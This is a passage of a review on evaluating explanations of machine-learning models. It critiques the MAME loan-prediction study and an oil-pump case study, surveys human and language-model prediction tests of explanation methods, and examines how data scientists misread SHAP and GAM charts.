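Ramamurthy and colleagues describe the screen in an earlier version of the paper. The top of the screen had a grid with a row for each of the method's four groups, or clusters, and a column for each important input. The colour of a square showed whether the input raised or lowered the predicted probability of repayment for that cluster, and by how much on average. A number in the square gave the cluster's average value for the input. A chart next to the grid showed the model's average predicted repayment for each cluster, and another chart below it ranked the inputs by importance. This display stayed the same for all ten applicants. Participants saw the current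 applicant's 22 financial figures beneath it.

Participants chose the cluster that each applicant most resembled. As a prediction test, they also guessed the model's predicted probability that the applicant would repay, on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%.

The mean squared error of the guesses was 0.033 with MAME, 0.11 with SP-LIME and 0.109 with Two Step. The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with each of the others. Participants chose the correct cluster for 7.5 of the ten applicants with MAME, 2.9 with SP-LIME and 0.7 with Two Step. The team compared pairs of methods using Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. MAME's advantage over each of the other methods had a p-value of 0.002 for guessing the output and below 0.0001 for choosing clusters.

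In their reply to the conference's reviewers, the researchers added an overall test of the guessing errors and reported F(2, 27) = 9.48 with p below 0.0001. The p-value should be about 0.0008, which doesn't change the conclusion. The choice of method accounted for about 41% of the variation in error between participants, a large effect even for a study of this size. The 27 degrees of freedom show that the researchers correctly treated the 30 people, not their 300 answers, as the independent observations.

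Participants using MAME clearly did better than those using the two rival methods. Ramamurthy and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that non-experts can use MAME's explanations to "quickly understand how the model works".

### Fidelity on the same loan data

If participants did better because MAME described the forest more faithfully, MAME should also have better fidelity scores. The team computed two such scores, R² and infidelity, for a random forest trained on the same 1,000 loan records.

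| | SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's output (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.109 | **0.033** |
| Correct clusters out of 10 | 2.9 | 0.7 | **7.5** |
| R² (higher is better) | **0.63** | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | **0.05** | 0.06 | 0.06 |

SP-LIME did slightly better than MAME on both fidelity scores, but its users' squared error was more than three times that of MAME's users. SP-LIME had the highest R² (0.63) and Two Step the lowest (0.43), yet their users' errors were almost identical.

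A third measure also showed little difference between the methods. The team correlated each method's overall importance scores for the inputs with the random forest's own importance scores. For the loan data, the correlations were 0.94 for plain LIME, 0.95 for Two Step and 0.96 for MAME.

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight, because the team averaged the scores over five divisions of the data into training and test sets but published no confidence intervals. The team also calculated infidelity against a single baseline, an artificial applicant with zero for every input, so the infidelity scores measure only how accurate the total of the attributions is. The explanations were not very accurate even on this easy test, since an infidelity of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 22 percentage points.

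MAME did better when Ramamurthy and colleagues also explained a neural network trained on the loan data. It had the best R², 0.25 against 0.19 for SP-LIME and 0.21 for Two Step, and the lowest infidelity. Across all five of the paper's datasets, MAME's infidelity was on average 11% lower than SP-LIME's for random forests and 34% lower for neural networks. If the participants had worked with the neural network, the human results and the fidelity scores would have favoured the same method. However, an R² of 0.25 means that even the best explanations left most of the variation in the model's output unexplained.

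The most important caveat is that each fidelity score is an average over every level of the tree, from one group to hundreds, whereas participants saw four clusters. For SP-LIME, the team averaged over every possible number of selected explanations. The averages therefore can't show whether MAME was more faithful than SP-LIME with four clusters and less faithful with several hundred.

Later work shows that this is a real possibility. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) also reduced large sets of local explanations to small ones, choosing them for how well they fit the model and how many cases they covered. As they added explanations, the gap between surrogate and model shrank quickly up to about five and hardly changed after that. An average over hundreds of levels therefore mostly reflects levels where the gap hardly changes, whereas at four explanations it is still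 shrinking quickly. On a dataset of census records, their small sets matched or beat those that SP-LIME selected.

However, the closest published evidence for the loan forest suggests no clear advantage for MAME. In the earlier version of the paper, Ramamurthy and colleagues plotted R² against the number of groups and called the results for random forests on this dataset "mixed". They suggested that a random forest with purely numerical inputs may be simple enough for a diverse selection of explanations, like SP-LIME's, to suffice. With neural networks, they found MAME ahead on the classification datasets when there were few groups. The loan plots came from a single split of the data, so they do not settle the question. A fidelity score for the four clusters that participants saw would have been more informative.

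### How a good grouping could help without correct attributions

Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much any of the explanations helped. Data scientists would suspect even without a chart that many late payments lower the chance of repayment. If people given only the 22 financial figures would have had an error of 0.07, MAME helped and the other two methods did harm. If their error would have been 0.03, MAME added nothing and the other two methods still did harm.

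If the model's predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, someone who answered 50% every time would have a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Participants with SP-LIME and Two Step did worse than that, while those with MAME did much better. The baseline would be lower if most of the model's actual predictions were near the middle and higher if most were near the extremes. Still, it is quite possible that the SP-LIME and Two Step groups would have done better by answering 50% every time.

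Choosing at random among four clusters would give an average of 2.5 correct answers out of ten on the cluster question. SP-LIME's 2.9 is close to that, but Two Step's 0.7 is far below it. Ten participants answered 100 cluster questions with Two Step and got about seven right. Random choice would do that badly only about three times in a million, so something on the screen consistently led them to a different cluster from the one the team scored as correct.

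The team counted as correct the cluster whose input contributions were closest to the applicant's. Participants could see the contributions for each cluster, but only the raw figures for the applicant. The natural approach was to compare those figures with each cluster's average values. This works if people with similar finances also have similar contributions within a method's clusters, and can fail badly otherwise. A high score therefore suggests that a method's clusters are easy to recognise from the raw figures, but not that the contributions describe the forest accurately, because the correct answers were themselves based on the explanations.

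Recognising the cluster also helped a lot with the other question, because the screen showed each cluster's average prediction. Suppose the model's predictions are evenly spread and the clusters divide them into four equal bands, with averages of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. A participant who always finds the right band and answers with its average has a mean squared error of 0.005. One who finds the right band three times out of four, and is one band off the rest of the time, has an error of about 0.02, which is lower than the 0.033 that participants with MAME achieved. Neither participant needs to know how any input affects the model.

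Real clusters may not be so regular, but MAME's were runs of neighbouring predictions, so this explanation of its success should be taken seriously. Participants who used only the numbers would have done just as well even if the colours showing the contributions had been wrong.

Two Step's poor result shows that forming runs is not enough by itself. A method can divide the applicants into four bands of useful size, or put nearly everyone into one band and a handful into each of the others. In the second case, the averages would be little help in understanding a typical applicant. The team reported that the clusters' important inputs and average predictions differed substantially between MAME and the other methods. Participants in different groups therefore saw different averages as well as different attributions, and the design can't separate the effects of the two. A group that saw MAME's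 clusters and averages without the attributions would have made it possible to separate them.

### The reviewers' questions

Four anonymous reviewers assessed the paper by Ramamurthy and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and several raised the same doubts. One asked whether matching the model's predictions shows that an explainer also matches the model's reasons, and recommended the paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

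In their reply, the researchers acknowledged that infidelity depends on the choice of baseline and pointed to R² as a second measure. But R² also measures how closely outputs match, so it does not answer the question. In the published paper, they added that both scores fit a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, under which an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's.

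That definition can be used to reject an explanation but not to confirm that it is faithful. Inferring faithfulness from matching outputs also requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind many tests of faithfulness and leave open whether it is valid. The savings surrogate shows that relying on it can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

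They classify prediction tests as relying on the same assumption. In such a test, a person reads the explanation and acts as the surrogate, and the score measures how well that person reproduces the model's outputs. So even if MAME had won on both the loan experiment and the R² scores, its attributions could still have been wrong.

Tests on real explainers confirm that an explanation can match a model's outputs without identifying the right inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) distinguishes fidelity error, the gap between the surrogate's outputs and the model's, from relevance error, which is how much the model's output differs among cases that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation attributes a loan approval to the applicant's income and low debt ratio. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants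 who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

In the experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the two proposed methods, but it consistently had a higher relevance error. LIME's fidelity error can be lower partly because it does not have to reproduce the model's output for the case it explains, which gives it more freedom to fit the surrounding cases. The proposed methods are designed for low relevance error, so the comparison favours them. Still, it shows that the method whose outputs best match the model's may not best identify the inputs that determine a decision.

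Another reviewer asked whether the method might produce something wrong if an analyst linked cases that don't belong together, and whether users might trust it more because the groups looked so uniform. The researchers answered that reasonable links are important, and that MAME outperformed competing methods even with links derived from the model's predictions. They defended the method's average performance but didn't address whether uniform-looking groups can mislead people. The published paper does warn that the links bias the tree, particularly at the lower levels, and that users must choose them carefully. It also says that MAME's explanations may need caution if the underlying local explainer is inaccurate.

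Two reviewers asked why people had done better with MAME. Ramamurthy and colleagues replied that the method was selective, that its clusters were homogeneous (the cases in each had similar values for the important inputs), and that it was still accurate about the prediction in each cluster. They give a similar list in the published paper, but there the third condition is that "the explanations are faithful". This is a different claim, because accurate predictions for each cluster would help participants guess the output whatever the attributions looked like. The experiment fits that reason at least as well as it fits faithfulness.

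A fourth reviewer wanted a comparison with a model that people can read directly, such as a linear model. If it performed nearly as well as the forest, a bank could use it instead and not have to explain a black box. The published experiments compare MAME only with SP-LIME and Two Step. A linear model can also be a strong competitor as a surrogate. On the census records, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a single linear model fitted to the black box matched its outputs on new cases better, on average, than the full set of local explanations did, but it was within their error tolerance for only about 60% of cases.

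### The oil-pump study

The team also showed MAME's explanations to an oil industry expert. The data came from sensors on pumps in 2,500 oil wells over four years, and a neural network predicted the probability of one type of failure, a physical defect in the pump. In this informal case study, the expert looked at clusters and commented on them but did not take a prediction test.

In the first part, the team gave MAME no information about which pumps were alike. The expert knew of four main groups of manufacturers, so the team picked the level of the tree with four clusters. The expert found two of them meaningful. Both consisted mainly of the same type of pump, but one contained pumps from two manufacturers with a good reputation and the other contained pumps from the mediocre ones. According to Ramamurthy and colleagues, this grouping matched field observations and increased the expert's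 trust in the model.

This part is some evidence, because MAME was given the number of clusters but found the distinction between them itself. But the expert judged the clusters by what was already known about pumps. A network might separate the two sets of manufacturers because it had learned how their pumps fail, or because their pumps happened to be in different kinds of wells. The fact that the expert recognized the groups doesn't show which of these is true, or whether the bars in each explanation were the right length.

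In the second part, the expert told the team which pumps should have similar explanations. The team entered this as 2,155 links between pumps from the same group of manufacturers, and gave Two Step the same links. They again picked the level with four clusters. The expert observed that MAME's clusters reproduced the manufacturer groups, while Two Step's were mixed. The expert also found two of MAME's explanations sensible. For instance, pumps that had stopped producing were more likely to have been run hard until they failed, which would explain why high speed and pressure counted towards a predicted defect. The expert's trust rose again.

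Here the agreement is partly circular. The links added a penalty when MAME gave different explanations to pumps that the expert had grouped together, so finding those groups in the output mainly confirms that the software used the information. The links did not guarantee this result, since Two Step had the same links and failed to recover the groups. The researchers attribute the difference to MAME's fit term, which also keeps explanations close to the network's outputs. But they published no fidelity scores for the pump network, so there is no direct evidence that the clusters the expert preferred described the network better.

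The two versions of the paper also differ on how well the clusters matched. In the earlier one, Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote that two of the four clusters in the second part were small and contained a mixture of pumps. In the published version, they described all four as "completely homogeneous". They may have rerun the analysis, because the number of levels they give for the tree in the first part rose from 94 to 426. In both versions, however, they measured success by how well the clusters agreed with what the expert already knew. That is a test of plausibility, and the expert had supplied part of the answer.

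## Whether people's ability to predict a model tracks faithfulness scores

In the loan study, the data scientists who predicted the model best had explanations that scored no higher on faithfulness, but the study compared only three methods. Other researchers have run prediction tests with many more people, mostly on text and photographs, and some have checked whether the methods with the best scores also help people most.

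### How a prediction test works

Participants study some cases along with the model's outputs and explanations of those outputs. They then guess the model's output for other cases, and their score is the share they get right. In *forward simulation* the other cases are new, such as a new applicant for the bank's loan model to assess. In *counterfactual simulation* they are altered versions of cases whose explanations the participants can see, such as a refused applicant whose debts have been halved.

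People's accuracy at predicting a model's output means little without a no-explanation group for comparison, because people also learn from the cases themselves and guess from general knowledge. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students predict the output of a model that classifies people's incomes. The students were right about 71% of the time before they saw any explanations, so a score of 73% with explanations would have been only a small improvement.

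An explanation can also reveal the model's answer. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, and a participant who sees it during the test can copy it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical attribution that encodes only the model's answer, which would let participants get every question right without learning anything about how the model works. Researchers can prevent this by removing the explanations during the test, or by explaining the original case and asking about an altered one.

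Participants may also ignore the model and answer with what they think is true. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83% of the time, so a participant who knew everyone's real income would have scored about 83% on ordinary cases without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, which cuts that participant's score to 50%.

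### Which explanations helped students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which they required because the explanations involve probabilities. The students had more relevant training than the general public but were not data scientists. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network, given a table of a person's details, would classify that person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

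The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for five inputs. Anchor gave a rule under which the model's answer would very probably stay the same. The decision-boundary method listed a series of small edits that would change the answer. The prototype method is itself a neural network, which classifies a case by its most similar stored example and shows that example. The composite method combined the other four.

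Students made their predictions without explanations, then studied the explanations and answered the same questions again. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

| Method | Text: change in accuracy (points) | Text: rating | Table: change in accuracy (points) | Table: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **4.78** | **+11.3** | **5.36** |
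| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | **+3.8** | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of question instead, the prototype method significantly improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Two of the twenty comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so LIME's gain is promising but not firmly established.

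Another weakness, raised by Colin and colleagues, is that everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may be practice. Practice should help with every method, and on tabular data scores rose with all five, by an average of nearly 5 points. Practice is unlikely to account for all of LIME's 11-point gain.

Students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Students gave the composite the second-highest rating on tabular data, although it hardly changed their accuracy. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students answered more accurately after seeing explanations they had rated highly. On tabular data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, a range consistent with no relationship or a modest positive one.

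One film review shows how an unfaithful explanation can lead to a wrong prediction. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", it classified the review as negative. LIME had given the three original words tiny weights, which implied that changing them would make little difference, so a student who understood the explanation perfectly would have predicted the wrong class. Prediction tests can therefore expose some unfaithful explanations, although Hase and Bansal did not compute fidelity scores to compare with the students' results.

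### Editing inputs instead of guessing outputs

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) added an editing task to the prediction task. They showed 173 online crowd workers hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. The workers guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident in it. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay.

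People are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, so the workers had little prior knowledge to rely on. During training they saw the model's confidence and the highlighted words update as they typed. During the test they still saw the confidence but not the highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, because some of Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

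The main model was BERT, a neural network that processes text. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues used a surrogate, a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. They trained it to imitate BERT on 13,700 more reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights. Another group also saw lists of the 20 words that counted most towards each answer.

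| Explanation of BERT | Correct guesses of BERT's answer | Average drop in BERT's confidence after edits in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| Surrogate highlights | **60.5%** | 14.9 |
| Surrogate highlights and word lists | 55.7% | **23.6** |

No explanation significantly improved workers' guesses about the model. The word lists helped a great deal with editing, and the workers who had them edited best, even though they guessed worst. A study that used only the prediction test would have missed this benefit.

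Success at editing is also better evidence of faithfulness. If a word on the list had no effect on BERT, replacing it would not lower BERT's confidence, so the lists must have contained many words that influenced BERT. This doesn't show that the surrogate was more faithful than integrated gradients, because workers can apply a list of words to the next review but may not be able to do the same with highlights on a single review. During training, while the highlights were still on screen, workers with integrated gradients lowered BERT's confidence by 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 without an explanation. LIME did not help even then.

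Workers followed LIME's highlights anyway. When their first edit replaced a word, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME, compared with 51% for integrated gradients and 47% for the surrogate. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less.

Arora and colleagues also tested explanations of a linear model, whose word weights are completely faithful because they describe exactly how it works. Workers who saw the weights guessed the model's answers correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% without them. While the weights were visible, workers' edits lowered the model's confidence by 21 points rather than 8, but most of that advantage disappeared in the test. A completely faithful explanation can therefore fail to improve people's predictions, perhaps because a reader who learns that a few words matter still can't add up the effects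 of a hundred others.

### Comparing human results with automatic scores

Three studies from 2021 compared people's performance with scores that software computed for the same explanation methods. All three used images and reported a weak relationship or none. They differ greatly in how well they test whether faithfulness helps people.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 crowd workers partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. An explanation method chose which pixels to show, starting with the 5% it ranked most important and increasing to 60% in ten steps. The workers named the emotion as soon as they could. The automatic score measured how well the model classified the same partly hidden faces, so it is similar to sufficiency.

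People did best with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time), and worst with plain gradients. The model's own performance gave no consistent ranking. However, the study provides little evidence about understanding a model, because the workers were recognising emotions, not predicting the model. Guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks, produces something close to a line drawing of the face, which conveys a smile well whether or not the model used those lines.

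In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the classifier. For two heatmap methods, GradCAM and extremal perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label), the researchers correlated the heatmaps' automatic scores with people's accuracy on the same images. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on photographs of everyday subjects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

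Even the highest of these correlations would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. However, the automatic scores measured plausibility, based on how well the heatmap overlapped with a box that a person had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow and gets a poor score. The low correlations therefore show that plausible heatmaps did not help people much, but not whether faithful ones would.

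The task may not have required a heatmap. On everyday images, people who saw only the confidence figure were right 72.4% of the time, and those with GradCAM were right 72.6% of the time. A third group, which scored 72.1%, saw a heatmap from software that picks out the most prominent object without using the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five with GradCAM averaged 68%, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 77%. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but expertise in machine learning did not obviously make the heatmaps useful.

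Colin and colleagues ran the most relevant of the three studies, because they used both a real prediction test and a real fidelity score. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three experiments, with about 30 people per condition. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice. One comparison group saw the same images and answers but no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions, made without reference to the model, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

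In the first experiment, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. By the last round, people with GradCAM predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the no-explanation group and 61% for those with the model-free maps. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, and the best methods raised people's average prediction accuracy across the rounds by about 13% relative to no explanation. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers.

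They then scored each method with a deletion test and plotted the scores against how much the method had helped people predict the model. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two experiments where heatmaps helped, some of the methods that scored as most faithful helped people least.

But the same data show that information about the model helps people predict it. The model-free maps didn't help in any of the experiments, while GradCAM raised accuracy by more than 20 points in the husky experiment. The deletion score failed to identify the most useful of six methods, but all six depend on the model, so this failure doesn't show that people can do equally well with explanations unrelated to the model.

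### Varying correctness directly

Methods such as GradCAM and plain gradients differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. GradCAM produces broad, smooth patches, while plain gradients produce scattered dots. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with a simulated classifier by creating the explanations themselves. The classifier sorted line charts of artificial data into two classes according to a pattern in one part of the line, and the heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Each participant had 20 practice questions with feedback and 20 test questions without it, with the heatmaps visible throughout.

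Participants predicted the classifier less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance.

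This is the best evidence that correctness itself affects prediction. It also suggests that earlier studies missed the effect because small differences between reasonably faithful methods may not matter to readers. But most participants in the two groups with the most correct heatmaps had no technical background, and a data scientist who reads charts every day might notice smaller errors.

Baer and colleagues cite a comparison by Kares and colleagues of three heatmap methods on photographs, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by self-reports, tests of understanding or automatic scores. This older finding still holds, because the newer experiment refutes only the stronger interpretation that correctness makes no difference to people.

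### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, so researchers increasingly give the prediction test to language models instead. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gave seven language models the questions from an earlier human experiment, such as whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it could refer to its earlier answers.

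Explanations can make people much more confident in predicting a model's answers to individual questions while barely improving their accuracy. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without and then with GPT-4's written explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

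A language model matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Explanations also seemed to help language models far more than they helped the volunteers. On the full set of questions, which covered explanations from three models, a stronger language-model judge gained about 15 percentage points and a weaker one about 31. Researchers who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people.

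Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a reason to doubt such scores. They asked language models to predict text classifiers' answers, half of which were wrong. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they saw only the text and the class names. Always giving the true answer would score 50%, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They could do this by solving the task themselves and making the same mistakes on difficult texts. Adding explanations changed their scores little.

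Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could then reveal which class was which, for example by linking "Class 0" with the word "surgeon". Poché and colleagues built an explanation that only identified the classes, and it outperformed every real method they compared it with. They tested language models with up to 15 billion parameters and without extended reasoning, so larger current models may make better use of explanations.

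Other results are more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own behaviour significantly improved predictions for every model tested. Some datasets were exceptions, and for several models, explanations of moral choices made predictions significantly worse. But *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for prediction tests, points out that explanations can help people predict a model that is usually right, even when the method that produced them has no access to the model. The benchmark therefore uses test questions that differ from the training questions, so that a predictor cannot succeed just by interpolating between answers it has already seen.

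Some researchers now treat prediction accuracy and faithfulness as the same thing. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) defines its faithfulness score as a language model's accuracy in a prediction test. Sun takes it as established that such accuracy correlates with how useful people find explanations, and uses an automated predictor to estimate usefulness. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Hase and Bansal's ratings and with the results from Hong and Roth's volunteers. And if prediction accuracy is the faithfulness score, researchers can't use that score to check whether faithful explanations help people predict the model.

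### Why the correlation might be weak

The simplest explanation is that the studies compared too few methods. With six methods, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, such an experiment would detect it only about one time in six. Any one of Colin and colleagues' experiments could therefore have missed a moderate positive relationship. With three methods, as in Biessmann and Refiano's study and the loan study, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. Nguyen and colleagues had 150 images per correlation, but some images had as few as two participants for each kind of explanation. Accuracy measured on so few answers is very noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero.

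The scores may also be bad measures of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues used a single deletion score, and the ranking of methods on such scores can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Baer and colleagues knew how correct each heatmap was without a score, and they did find an effect on people, which is consistent with this explanation.

Alternatively, the scores may be right and the explanations too hard to use. The clearest case is Arora and colleagues' linear model, whose weights were exact but did not improve people's predictions. Colin and colleagues looked for the same problem in their heatmaps, measuring simplicity by how small a file each heatmap compressed to. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in the husky experiment, but the leaf experiment was inconclusive and complexity did not explain the failure with foxes. How similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes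 was a better predictor than complexity. An entirely faithful heatmap can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears without showing whether it responds to large ears or pointed ones, which the reader needs to know to predict its output.

Finally, people can do some tasks without the explanation. This is probably the main problem with the emotion and labelling tasks, where people could answer from the image alone. It accounts less convincingly for the results of Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, where people without useful heatmaps did much worse.

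One experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would plant a known rule in a model, as in the tests of fidelity scores, and prepare explanations at several levels of correctness, each in an easy-to-read and a hard-to-read display. They would make many versions of each explanation to address the problem of small numbers, include a group that sees no explanation, and compute the usual scores for the exact explanations participants saw. If participants' accuracy in predicting the model tracked the explanations' true correctness but not the scores, the scores would be at fault. If accuracy tracked correctness only in the easy-to-read display, the problem would be readability. If the group without explanations did as well as the others, the task would be unsuitable.

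The participants should also be data scientists. The studies of heatmaps and highlighted words relied on crowd workers or the general public, except for Hase and Bansal's students and Nguyen and colleagues' 11 researchers. Of these comparisons, only the loan study tested data scientists, and it had no group without an explanation.

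## How data scientists read and misread explanation tools

Several studies have tested data scientists with the kind of explanation tools they use at work. Most examine whether participants notice problems with the data, the model or the explanation. In the most detailed study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two common tools and then surveyed 197.

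### Finding faults with the help of a chart

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems that often arise in their work, then built six such problems into a task. Each of the 11 participants received census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining the model. Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM) with its own curves, and the other five used a gradient-boosted model with SHAP charts.

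| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The ages of 10% of high earners were all 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employment had three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly working hours were in broad bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
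| Too few cases | A question asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing. That average overstates how much the charts helped, because people can doubt a model trained on data from 1994 without seeing a chart. Participants noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable was 5.0.

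The false ages show how such a fault gets into a model. Suppose the data contain 10,000 high earners and 1,000 people who are really 38, 300 of whom are high earners. Changing the age of a random tenth of the high earners to 38 adds about 970 people at that age and raises the share of high earners among them from 30% to about 64%. The model learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot, and the chart for age has a spike at 38. One participant with a GAM saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

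That chart was faithful, because the GAM did treat 38-year-olds this way. The participant mistook the pattern for a fact about incomes, when it was a sign of a problem in the data. Another participant, who used SHAP, ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with the chart, and concluded "All's good!" The test could not have exposed the problem, because it and the model both relied on data containing the false ages.

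Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. One did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two others distrusted the tools and made little use of them. One of these two could not work out how SHAP calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every answer.

Over-trust was much less obvious in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis that repeated the observation with ten data scientists at the bank ING. The task used the same home-equity loan records as the MAME experiment, and Baghele planted a similar spike in one input. Nine of the ten noticed it, compared with four of the 11 in the original study, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. On average, they rated the model's readiness for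 deployment at 2.85 out of 7.

The bank's staff still found only two of seven problems on average, and they often noticed something odd without pursuing it. One asked why the curve jumped, then gave the highest rating for confidence that the explanation was reasonable. The two studies also differed in ways that could explain the gap. Baghele's participants worked with data from their own industry, and they answered aloud, so passing doubts were more likely to be recorded.

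### When the chart itself is false

For their survey, Kaur and colleagues used the same data and models. They randomly assigned each of the 197 participants to GAM or SHAP charts, in either a normal or a manipulated version. In the manipulated versions, they left the models unchanged but rearranged the input names in the charts of overall importance and of single predictions, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. In the loan example, this would be like putting the label "weekday of application" on the bar for debt.

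The researchers had registered eight outcomes before they analysed the data:

| Outcome | Manipulated compared with normal charts | GAM compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | No difference found | Higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference found | Higher |
| Mental effort | No difference found | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference found | No difference found |
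| Confidence that the model was reasonable | **Lower** | Lower, but only with manipulated charts |
| Suspicions about the data or model | No difference found | No difference found |
| Suspicions about the tool | No difference found | No difference found |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No difference found | No difference found |

Participants shown false charts had less confidence in the model. They evidently sensed that something was odd but blamed the model, which was no worse than the one the other participants saw. Their confidence in the false explanation did not fall. An unlikely input at the top of a chart can mean either that the model is bad or that the chart is wrong, and these participants could not tell which because the survey did not let them change an input and run the model again. A bank whose staff made the same mistake might discard a sound model and keep using the faulty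 explanation tool.

The effect on confidence in the model is fairly secure. Kaur and colleagues report it as F(1, 101) = 25.05. A comparison of all 197 people should have about 193 degrees of freedom, not 101, but an F of 25 would be highly significant either way. The findings of no difference are less secure. Each of the four groups had about 50 people, so a comparison of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than half a standard deviation. False charts may therefore have slightly lowered confidence in the explanations without the survey detecting it.

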